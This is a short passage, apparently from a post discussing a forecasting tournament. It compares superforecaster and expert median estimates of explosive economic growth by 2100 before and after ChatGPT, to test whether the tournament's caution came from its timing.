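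A reader of Hadshar's post thought the tournament's forecasts looked so cautious because they predated ChatGPT. As a rough check, we can compare answers to a question the organizers asked in both the tournament and the follow-up survey. They asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, which few people expect without very powerful AI. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up. The experts' median fell from 17% to 10%, though only ten experts answered the first time and 58 the second. There is no sign that ChatGPT made either group expect more from AI, but some participants may have answered the follow-up before it came out.
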